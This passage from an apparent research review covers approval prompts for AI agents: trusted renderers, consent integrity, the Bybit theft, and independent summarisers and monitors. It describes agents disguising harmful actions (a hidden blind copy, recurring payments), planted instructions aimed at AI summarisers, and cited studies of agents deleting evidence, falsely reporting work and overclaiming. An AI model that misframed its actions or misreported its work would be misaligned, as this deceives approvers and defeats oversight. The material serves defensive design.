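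This doesn't prevent some kinds of deception. Jackson and colleagues point out that protecting a password doesn't help if the attacker asks for other sensitive information. Similarly, an agent could ask for a payment card number in the chat without showing an approval card. A user can also approve a harmful action on a genuine approval card.

People therefore need a way to check a request, and it has to be easy enough that they will use it. One of Dhamija and colleagues' participants opened a second browser window for each site, typed in the address by hand and sometimes searched for the company as well. He judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly, the best score in the study. He had started doing this after a phishing attack on a relative, and few people would go to that trouble for every request. But software can do much of the checking. For the flour invoice, the card could take the account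 number used in the bakery's last payment to the supplier from the bank's records, not from anything the agent wrote, and show it beside the new one. The owner would see at once that the number had changed and would know what to ask when phoning the supplier.

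## Showing the action instead of the agent's description

The bakery's card can show the supplier's old account number beside the new one only if a program other than the agent builds the card. A trusted renderer is such a program, and it builds the whole card from the actual tool call. It is the main defence against misframed requests because the agent no longer chooses the words that describe its action.

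### How a trusted renderer builds a card

The renderer first has to intercept the agent's call, so it sits between the agent and its tools, and nothing consequential can run without passing through it. It is simple to tell what a call will do when the agent calls a payment tool with a named payee and amount. It is harder in a web browser, where the call may be only "click button 12". *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a renderer built for this case. It looks up the button, finds the form that the button submits, and reads the form's destination and every filled-in field, including fields that are invisible on the page. In one of the paper's test pages, a button labelled "Save draft" submitted a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger.

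Next, the renderer puts the call into a standard form, because the same action can be written in several ways and different actions can look alike. The system in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) turns each file path into a full location and follows symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files. It converts email addresses to lower case and encodes foreign letters in domain names, which exposes many lookalikes. It refuses any call with an argument that isn't on the tool's fixed list. A call may include only one amount, so an agent can't disguise a large payment by adding a second figure that appears to cancel it.

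The renderer then works out what the call will do, which takes little decoding for a payment but may take a lot for a shell command. Weng's prototype strips out padding, unwraps layers of encoding and opens any script the command would run. This helps with requests like the setup script mentioned earlier. The prototype also tracks where files came from, so running a script the agent downloaded earlier appears on the card as running code from the internet. In one example, the agent said it was applying recommended editor settings, but the card carried a warning that the command would execute code fetched from the network.

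The card must then list every recipient, account, amount, file path and network destination. This is easy to get wrong. The procedure Irshad and colleagues published stores one recipient per form and overwrites it whenever it finds another, so the card for a form with two recipients would name only one.

Finally, if the card includes the agent's own explanation, the renderer puts it in a separate box labelled untrusted. In the flour invoice example, the agent could still write "pay flour invoice, £640" in that box, but the rest of the card would show a payment of £640 every month.

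### What you see is what you sign

This idea comes from digital signatures, which show that the holder of a key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature covers the file's bits, while the signer sees only what a program displays. A document with a built-in macro can show one text when someone signs it and another later, and the signature remains valid. Security engineers therefore adopted the requirement "what you see is what you sign".

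The phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is a slight overstatement. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call it "intrinsically wrong" in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, because a signer never sees the bits, only one possible representation of them. An approval card likewise shows only one possible representation of the agent's call. Even if the renderer is accurate, its designer has to choose how to represent the call and which details come first.

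Some banks applied the requirement by giving customers a small device that displayed the transaction, because malware could change what a browser showed. Hardware wallets, which hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, similarly show each transaction on their own screen and sign it only when the owner agrees. The details go from a protected chip to the screen without passing through software on the computer.

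Weng sees two differences between wallets and agents. With a wallet, the danger is that other software on the computer will change the display, whereas an agent often writes the display itself. Weng also says that a wallet's transaction becomes readable after a little decoding, while an agent's action may be an obscure low-level command. This second contrast is too sharp, because wallet transactions can be very hard to read, which contributed to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

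### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page provided by another company, Safe{Wallet}, and signed them with their own wallets. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the attackers took over the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and used it to alter the page. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer from Bybit's offline wallet to its online wallet, but they were giving the attackers control of the offline wallet.

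*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the signers probably saw. The altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transaction, the page sent a different one for signing and then restored the original details, so the other signers would also have seen the transfer they expected.

The signers' wallets received the real transaction, but this was little help. Some hardware wallets could display its fields, while others would have required the owner to sign without seeing them, which is known as blind signing. Even the fuller display was mostly long strings of characters with no obvious meaning. The most important difference from a normal transfer was the operation type, which had changed from 0 to 1. A signer who noticed the change might still have accepted it, because Bybit had approved a legitimate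 transaction of the same type in January.

The signers relied on a clear but false display instead of an accurate one that was hard to read. Communications of the ACM, citing the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, reports that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the hardware device. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because every signer was looking at the same compromised page.

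Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer. A script there would calculate the transaction's hash, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and signers would compare it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. This would have exposed the substitution, but the comparison is difficult for people. Most participants in the early phishing experiment missed two v's in place of a w, and a hash is much harder to read than a web address. It would be better for a program to compare the hashes and refuse to continue if they differ.

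Bybit's signers trusted Safe{Wallet}'s page as an approver trusts a renderer, so the theft also shows that attackers can target the renderer itself. A coding agent that could edit the program displaying its approval cards would be in the same position as those attackers. The agent therefore must not be able to change the renderer's code or its updates either.

Ethereum, the network that Bybit's stolen funds were on, now has a standard meant to make transactions readable. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, introduced the approach in 2023. In May 2026, a group including wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it as a shared standard (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). Anyone can write a plain description of what a type of transaction does. Independent reviewers check the descriptions, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust.

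Agents need something similar, because a renderer can't list every recipient unless the arguments that contain recipients are labelled. If a tool's developer labels an account number as a reference number, the card will repeat the mistake even if the renderer works correctly. Someone other than the developer should review these labels, at least for tools that move money or send data outside the organisation.

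### Consent integrity

Weng adapted the signing requirement to agents in June 2026 and called the result consent integrity. A system has this property if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. The person sees a representation that a trusted program computed from the action itself, not from anything the agent wrote.
2. The representation includes every fact relevant to security, even if the agent has disguised it. These facts include where data will go, whether the action runs code from the internet, reads passwords or keys, gains higher privileges or destroys something permanently, and whether it writes outside the project's folder.
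3. The request and the answer travel over a trusted path, which the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. No other action can run under the person's consent.

The first two conditions concern the display, and a card can meet one without the other. A card that prints the raw command is built from the real action, but the approver may still not realize that the command sends a file to a stranger.

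No program can work out what every possible command will do, so none can fully meet the second condition. A compiled program that the agent found, for example, may be impossible to assess from the outside. Weng defines a weaker version of the condition, whose guarantee depends on how much the renderer's analysis can establish. The card shows every security-relevant fact that the analysis finds and marks anything the analysis can't classify as uninspectable. The aim is that no dangerous action appears harmless on the card, even if the card doesn't always show why the action is dangerous.

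Weng's prototype doesn't achieve this. It did well on 22 malicious cases that Weng had written, explaining 17 and marking five uninspectable. The more informative test used an independent catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary command-line tools, which Weng expanded into 1,330 commands. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of these, marked 792 uninspectable and treated 133 as harmless. All 133 used programs on its list of trusted tools, and shortening that list would produce more prompts for ordinary commands.

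So an approver would usually see a warning without an explanation. The label "uninspectable" is accurate, but it doesn't help the approver decide whether to approve. A sensible default would be to refuse such a request and have the agent do the job with simpler commands that the renderer can decode.

### The hidden copy and the rules for a card

Kodathala and colleagues give an example of what an agent's description can leave out. A user asks a compromised agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an address an attacker controls. Its description correctly gives the file, the boss's address and the subject line, but omits the blind copy.

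If the approval card contains only this description, even a careful reader has nothing to object to, because every word is true. A trusted card for the same call names both addresses in its title and adds a line saying there are two recipients. The agent's description still appears at the bottom, marked as untrusted. The researchers showed both cards to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved the request on the first card and refused it on the second.

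The trusted card follows six rules, each aimed at a different way of misleading an approver.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Put values in quotation marks and show their types, so that different actions always produce different cards | Two actions that look the same to the approver |
| Make invisible characters visible, shorten runs of blanks and flag very long values | Harmful text that is off the screen |
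| Keep argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section | An argument whose name looks like one of the card's own labels |
| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and check whether each recipient is new | A second recipient in a field that few people read |
| Flag commands that contain code for another program to run | Harmful code inside an ordinary-looking command |
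| Collapse the agent's explanation and label it untrusted | An approver who decides from the agent's account |

Existing software often breaks these rules. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval forms in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, produced identical requests, and both went through after approval. A sample card for Google's agent payment system showed a name chosen by the merchant, but the user's approval applied to the merchant's identification number, so two different payees could look the same.

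These are weaknesses in default features and sample code, and a careful developer can avoid them. The Model Context Protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode. But developers have to do most of this work themselves. The researchers audited ten frameworks and tools for running agents, and only OpenClaw came with a card that exposes invisible characters and limits the length of values.

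### How much an accurate card helps

To measure the effect of the card, Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a program on a separate computer that receives an agent's tool calls and asks for approval. They could change what the approver saw while keeping everything else the same. No people took part. The approvers were programs with fixed rules for deciding:

- One compared the whole card with the card that the user's task should have produced, and refused if they differed. The researchers regard it as an upper bound, because no person would be this thorough.
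- Another believed the agent's text whenever the card included any.
- A third read only the most prominent fields and missed some differences at rates the researchers assumed. For example, it had a 20% chance of missing a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign.

The attacks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The researchers made 609 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a harmful one that an outsider might plant. In the main test, the agent requested the harmful action but described it as the action the user was expecting. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

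| What the card shows | Approver who compares the card with the task | Approver who trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Full action and agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Full action without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When approvers saw only the agent's description, the most careful one did no better than the one who believed everything the agent wrote. The trusted card reduced the attack success rate for the careful approver from 0.54 to 0.03. The remaining successful attacks all used actions that the system allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page, so no card could have stopped them.

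The fall is this large mainly because the researchers defined the careful approver to refuse any card that doesn't match the task, so it will catch nearly every attack once the card is accurate. The experiment shows that ASU displays the right information, but it doesn't measure how many attacks ASU would stop in an office. The approver with imperfect attention is somewhat closer to a real person. In a smaller scripted test against this approver, an agent tried to send a report to an attacker while describing the expected email. It always succeeded when it wrote the card itself, and 10% of the time with the trusted card.

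Irshad and colleagues' browser test has a similar limitation. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with a card based on the web page's own labels and 0% with their trusted card. The trusted card also displayed risk warnings, and they programmed the simulated approver to refuse every request that had one. The 0% therefore doesn't show that an approver would have spotted the attacks from the facts on the card, though they attribute the whole difference between the two cards to accuracy. The attacks that reached approval failed because of either the rules for issuing warnings or a separate check that caught a web page changing the payee after the approver had agreed.

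The warning rules may also raise too many alarms in everyday use. They flag any payment whose amount the user didn't mention, and any outside recipient the user didn't name. No harmless tasks were blocked in the test, but those tasks either had no outside recipient or used details the user had supplied. If the bakery's owner says only "pay this month's invoices", every invoice will carry a warning.

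An accurate card can also fail by showing too little. Payment systems traditionally show the payee and the amount, and European rules require the payer to see both. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card with only those two fields, using the imperfect approver and an agent that described its actions honestly. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% when the card showed the full action. An email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, and a card designed for payments shows neither. Even a payment may need more than those two fields, since "£640 to the flour supplier" accurately describes the first instalment of a monthly payment but doesn't show that it will repeat.

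### Whether to show the agent's explanation

The full trusted card gave no benefit to the approver who trusts the agent's text, because attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.54, the same as when the agent wrote the whole card. Removing the agent's explanation reduced the rate to 0.05. Even a card showing only the payee and amount was much safer for this approver than a complete card that included the explanation.

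Kodathala and colleagues also examined ASU with Tamarin, a program that can prove a security protocol resists attack under stated assumptions. Tamarin proved that no action runs unless the person has approved it, but the proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card. When the researchers removed this assumption, Tamarin found the obvious attack, in which the agent writes that it is sending 5 to Alice, the call sends 500 to an attacker, and the person approves. The system still records a valid signature for the payment of 500, so an investigator would later find what looks like informed consent.

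Real approvers will fall somewhere between these simulated extremes. In the study, the explanation had almost no effect on the language models' decisions when the real action was shown. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. People may be easier to influence. In the banking experiment, nearly all the customers entered their passwords after a notice explained why their security picture was missing. An "untrusted" label only helps if the approver remembers it while reading a convincing explanation.

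The explanation may still be worth including. A tool call shows what will happen but not why, and an approver may need the reason to judge an unfamiliar request. If the flour supplier has changed its name, the bakery's owner might refuse a legitimate payment, or ask the agent about it in the chat, where the same explanation would appear without a warning label.

However, the reason for an action can often come from a safer source than the agent. The program can show the user's original instruction beside the action, or open the invoice directly from the mailbox. The invoice might also be false, but the owner can examine it without relying on the agent's summary. Irshad and colleagues' card shows whether each detail came from the user or the web page, which gives an approver some context without quoting the agent.

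For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the best default is therefore to leave the agent's explanation off the card and provide the context from these other sources. For less serious actions, putting the explanation in a collapsed box is a reasonable compromise, since the approver has to see the facts before choosing to read it. No experiment has yet compared these arrangements by testing them on human approvers, so it is unknown how much less safe a collapsed box is.

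### Whether people understand an accurate card

Weng, Irshad and colleagues, and Kodathala and colleagues all leave open whether people would understand their cards. A trusted renderer can only make the harm in a misframed request visible, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was in full view. A card that explains the danger in plain words might work better than the raw command those testers saw.

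The closest evidence from people comes from cryptocurrency wallets. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 wallet users about what they check before signing. Among them, 78% said they look at the amount and 71% at the recipient, but few check details such as when a permission expires. Participants found the names of the functions a transaction would run especially hard to understand, and some said these names were meant only for developers.

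Qin and Duan then showed 30 people simulated requests from a popular wallet. Thirteen agreed to an ordinary spending request, and thirteen agreed to one from a suspicious contract. Participants rated the two requests almost equally risky. This suggests that they couldn't tell the difference, even though most had used wallets for more than a year.

People can approve a request even when they understand that it is risky. Participants rated a request for permission to spend an unlimited amount as the riskiest of the eight they saw, at 4.33 out of 5, yet 12 of the 30 still agreed to it. They had no real money at stake, which may have made them less careful.

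The researchers built a prototype that explains signing requests in plain language and warns about risks. In an experiment with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those who saw an ordinary wallet screen. They also found the requests clearer and reported less mental effort. This is the best evidence that decoding helps both people and simulated approvers, but the prototype combined explanations with warnings, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

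The prototype also made people more confident in their decisions. This is good when they are right, but participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were often confident about code whose defects they had missed. A test of an approval card should therefore measure which requests people refuse, not how clear or reassuring they find the card.

Because most people look at the amount and the recipient, the survey also suggests putting any detail that changes the meaning of either right beside it. A card for the flour invoice should say "£640 every month" in its title. Putting the frequency on its own line further down would be just as accurate, but the owner would be more likely to miss it.

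## Independent summaries of what an action will do

Some actions are too long or too technical for anyone to judge from their details, even when the approval request shows them accurately. A coding agent might ask to run a 300-line script, and few approvers could say what it does even if they could see every line. Approvers need a summary written by someone other than the agent.

In the forum post *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asks for a way to have a command explained before approving it. The workaround is to ask in the chat, but then the agent that wrote the command also writes the explanation.

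### Templates, decoders and language models

A fixed template is a sentence with blanks that a program fills in from the tool call, such as "Pay (amount) to (payee) every (period)". A rule-based decoder works out an action's effects from a set of rules, as Weng's prototype does for shell commands. A second language model writes a free-form description of the action.

| Summariser | What it can express | What it tends to miss | How an agent could mislead it |
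|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Actions its author foresaw | Any argument without a blank | With misleading names or values |
| Rule-based decoder | Any effect its rules cover | Unfamiliar programs, and the point of the action | By acting in ways its rules don't cover |
| Second language model | Almost anything, in plain words | Details it happens to overlook | With text that persuades or instructs it |

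Templates suit simple tools, such as those for payments, but someone has to maintain them. If the bakery's payment tool gains a field for a second payee and nobody updates the template, the summary will leave out the second payee.

Decoders cover more cases but often return no answer, as Weng's did for more than half of its test commands. They can also mislead when they work as intended. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited programs that detect behaviours in agents' records, and found that their output could be correct under their own rules but incomplete or misleading as a description. For example, "overwrites one file" correctly describes a command that destroys the only copy of a firm's accounts, but omits that loss.

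A language model could explain why that file matters, but its mistakes are harder to predict. The safest arrangement shows the facts from the template or decoder first, with the model's explanation below. The model then only describes the action, unlike Anthropic's automated reviewer, which decides whether to allow it.

### What the summariser should see

A summariser needs the user's original instruction, word for word, and the exact arguments of the pending tool call. It also needs a record of what the agent has done so far, made by a program that the agent can't alter.

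That record should include the effects of earlier steps as well as the commands. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a language model that read the record of an agent's actions with one that inspected what the agent had changed. In two test environments, the first model found 53% of the confirmed harms, and the two together found 94%. On another set of tests, adding the second model raised the share from 67% to 77%.

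An agent can remove evidence of what it did, so inspecting only the final state isn't enough. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents in software projects where a planted file could run in place of an ordinary library. Some agents deleted or overwrote the file that showed the planted code had run, and only an independent history of the file system revealed it. The agents mentioned the security problem in their final reports in 13 of the 62 trials where the code ran, and in three of those 13 reports they falsely denied that it had run.

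Whoever writes the summary should not see the agent's own account. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Many such claims appear alongside real work. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place.

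*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were asked to review a collection of files. Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

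Other studies report much better results. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 code changes that agents had submitted for review and found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 1.7%. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their changes.

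These results conflict less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues' automated score checked signs such as whether files of the types mentioned had changed, and it missed 45% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample. The other paper measured the similarity between the description and the code, which would hardly change if an agent wrote "all tests pass" when two had failed. Agents usually describe the right piece of work, but they often get something wrong about it.

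These studies all examine finished work, while an approver judges an action that has not yet happened. But approval requests often depend on claims about earlier steps. For example, "All tests pass, so may I publish the new version?" is a reasonable request only if the tests did pass.

An agent's account may also be least accurate when the approver most needs it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions and found that the further an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

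The agent's account is still useful to a separate checker. Yang and colleagues built such a checker on GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. Given an agent's report and the records of its work, the checker found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A firm could therefore have one program write the summary without using the agent's account, and another compare the account with the records. Any contradiction would be worth showing to the approver.

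### How accurate a second model's summary is

The most direct measurement comes from *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025). Anthropic had a model summarise individual interactions in which Claude operated a computer, then summarise those summaries. The aim was to find misuse that only shows up across many interactions, such as fraudulent clicking on advertisements. Staff compared a sample of the individual summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm.

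These are good results for a model that is now old, though the raters worked for the company that built the system. A 4% failure rate is more serious for approvals than for monitoring. Someone who reads 50 summaries a day would see about two that were too inaccurate to rely on, without knowing which. The summaries also described users' activity, so the figures don't show how the summariser would cope with an agent trying to deceive it.

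Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got worse results with a smaller model. They asked it whether the log supported claims in agents' reports, and checked 99 of its answers by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. These claims were probably harder than average, because simpler matching rules had failed to settle them. Even so, the contrast with Yang and colleagues' checker suggests that a second model needs testing on the actual task before anyone relies on it.

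### Harm that no single step reveals

Sometimes a complete and accurate summary of the pending action isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

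This request looks acceptable because the agent may use email, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The problem is the connection between the file, the data it came from and the user's restriction. The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a permitted action completes a forbidden series of steps.

Their solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of each operation, with its arguments, the files and accounts involved, and its observed effects. It also tracks where data came from. When the agent creates a file *z′* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits everything in their histories:

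*L(z′)* ⊇ *L(z₁)* ∪ … ∪ *L(zₖ)*

Here *L* is the set of sources that a file may draw on. Since report.csv came from the raw invoice rows, those rows stay in its history and in the history of any renamed copy. This is deliberately cautious, so *L* may include an input that the agent read but copied nothing from.

A legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so a list of sources can't distinguish it from report.csv. The monitor behind the ledger therefore has to consider how the agent made the file, which is why the record includes the operations. It then gives one of three verdicts:

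- **Unknown:** the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- **Violation:** the record is complete enough, and the action would break the user's restriction.
- **Allowed:** the record is complete enough, and the monitor finds no violation.

Having a separate verdict for missing evidence means that the monitor doesn't treat a gap in the record as a sign of safety.

The approval card follows four design principles:

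1. **Restate the user's intent.** The card quotes the original restriction, so that the approver doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the record, and the program checks again if they change after the review.
3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement combines the pending action with the relevant history. In the example, it explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
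4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, and any gaps in the evidence are visible.

The statement describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction.

### Testing the ledger on people

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, giving 960 decisions. The first interface, a conventional prompt, showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence.

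| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The share of unsafe requests they approved fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first interface and the third. But the third interface introduced the restriction and the log together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. This matters because any product could quote the user's instruction on the card, while a reliable log takes far more work.

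The evidence that reorganising the facts helps is weaker. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore prevent many unsafe approvals or none. The adjusted rate of legitimate approvals was 1.7 points higher with the log, also with a wide interval.

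The ledger seemed to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log, although the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. It still took twice as long as the conventional prompt and required much more effort. A firm would have reason to reserve it for requests where the history matters.

The ledger didn't help with the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a connection across several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram might work better.

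These figures probably overstate how well all four interfaces work, because half of the requests were harmful, and approvers who rarely see such requests will be less suspicious. The researchers also don't report assigning people to the interfaces at random.

### How well the monitor finds violations

The consequence statement was always correct in the user study, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor's accuracy separately on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions. It flagged 107 of the harmful actions (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms on five harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two. It detected 95.0% of violations that were evident from the pending call alone and 86.2% of those spread over several steps.

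If people refused 75.8% of the violations that the monitor found, the same rate as with the ledger, and none of those it missed, they would catch about 68% of all violations. They would probably notice some of the missed violations unaided, but the ledger might give them little reason to look.

The researchers also removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. It detected only 60.0% of the violations spread over several steps when it couldn't track where data came from, and 20.0% when it had no memory of earlier steps. When it no longer compared actions with the user's restriction, detection fell to 37.5% and false alarms rose from 4.2% to 12.5%, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for the user's own instruction.

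Detection also fell to 75.0% against attacks adapted to the monitor, and to 63.8% when the record was incomplete. Incomplete records may be harder to avoid than adapted attacks, since many real tools don't report everything they do.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models as agents, blocking every "violation" and "unknown" reduced the number of harmful effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. The number of harmless tasks completed fell by only four in each set of 120. But with incomplete records, the agents completed just 76.7% of harmless tasks, because the monitor blocked everything it couldn't judge. The researchers suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing. This is a good use of an approver's attention if such cases are fairly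 rare.

### Omissions and planted instructions

Every summary leaves something out, and sometimes the missing detail is the harmful one, like the blind copy in the earlier email example. The agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study mentioned only about one action in eleven in their final reports. Some omissions are unavoidable, even for an independent summariser, because the median session had 59 actions and readers don't want a report as long as the log.

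Descriptions that don't match the work often omit part of it. Gong and colleagues classified 432 such descriptions by hand and found that 22.0% understated the scope of the change, while 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made.

The best protection is to always keep the trusted renderer's list of facts on the card, so that the second model can add an explanation but can't remove a fact. The model should also cite the events it relies on. In Anthropic's monitoring system, reviewers check the cited interactions and a random sample of others, which gives them a chance to find something the summary left out. These measures don't help with a harm that nobody thought to put on the renderer's list.

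A second model may also read the same planted text that misled the agent. A script could contain a comment, addressed to any AI that summarises it, describing the script as routine maintenance. Unlike templates and decoders, a language model might follow instructions in the material it processes.

The summariser should have no tools, so that a successful attack can only produce a false sentence. Where possible, it should work from the decoded facts and recorded events instead of the original documents. This reduces its exposure to planted text but doesn't remove it, since an attacker can also put text in a file name. A program can then compare the summary with the decoded facts and hold the request if, for example, the summary leaves out a recipient. Sumers and colleagues also keep their summariser's exact instructions secret, which makes an attack harder to prepare, but a summariser's security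 shouldn't depend on that secrecy.

### Blind spots shared by similar models

A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

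It seems natural to choose a summariser from a different company, but this may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept a share of

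*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family using one method, that share rises to 9.8%. Choosing the second model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share to 8.2%. Staying within the family but halving the second model's error rate lowers the share to 6.3%. In this example, choosing a more accurate summariser helps more than choosing one from another family.

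The measured benefit was similarly small. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Both methods used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and the claims were factual statements, so the exact figures may not apply to summaries of tool calls.

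Separating the reviewer from the agent can help even when both use the same model, because a model may recognise harm as a reviewer that it would cause as an agent. *SEAM* (2026) tested five model configurations on harmful computer tasks, both as agents and as reviewers shown the same view. As reviewers, they answered "stop" on 62% to 97% of the tasks. They still carried out the harmful action as agents in 16% to 68% of the tasks where they had answered "stop".

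A fresh copy of the agent's model hasn't read everything the agent has read, so it may never have seen the text that compromised the agent. But if training gave the model a hidden flaw, the copy will have it too. Facts from a decoder provide a check that doesn't depend on either copy.

### False confidence

A clear summary can make people more confident in a wrong decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it.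 Only half of the participants affected by that estimate noticed it.

The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The study tested the designs on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to list assumptions instead of only retelling the steps.

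For the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the full record. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary record, but the study had too few people for that difference to mean much. When participants accepted a wrong answer, however, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

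One likely reason is that the researchers based the list on the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the list showed a green tick beside it. A summariser that works from recorded events would avoid this mistake, but if it wrongly ticked a requirement for some other reason, the tick would be just as persuasive.

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study were slightly better at judging their own accuracy with the ledger than with the log. But they never saw an incorrect consequence statement, so the result shows only that a correct summary can improve people's judgment. The researchers propose testing whether approvers notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Until that study has results, a summary should not use green ticks or call an action safe. It should describe what will happen, link to the evidence and state plainly what the summariser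 could not establish.

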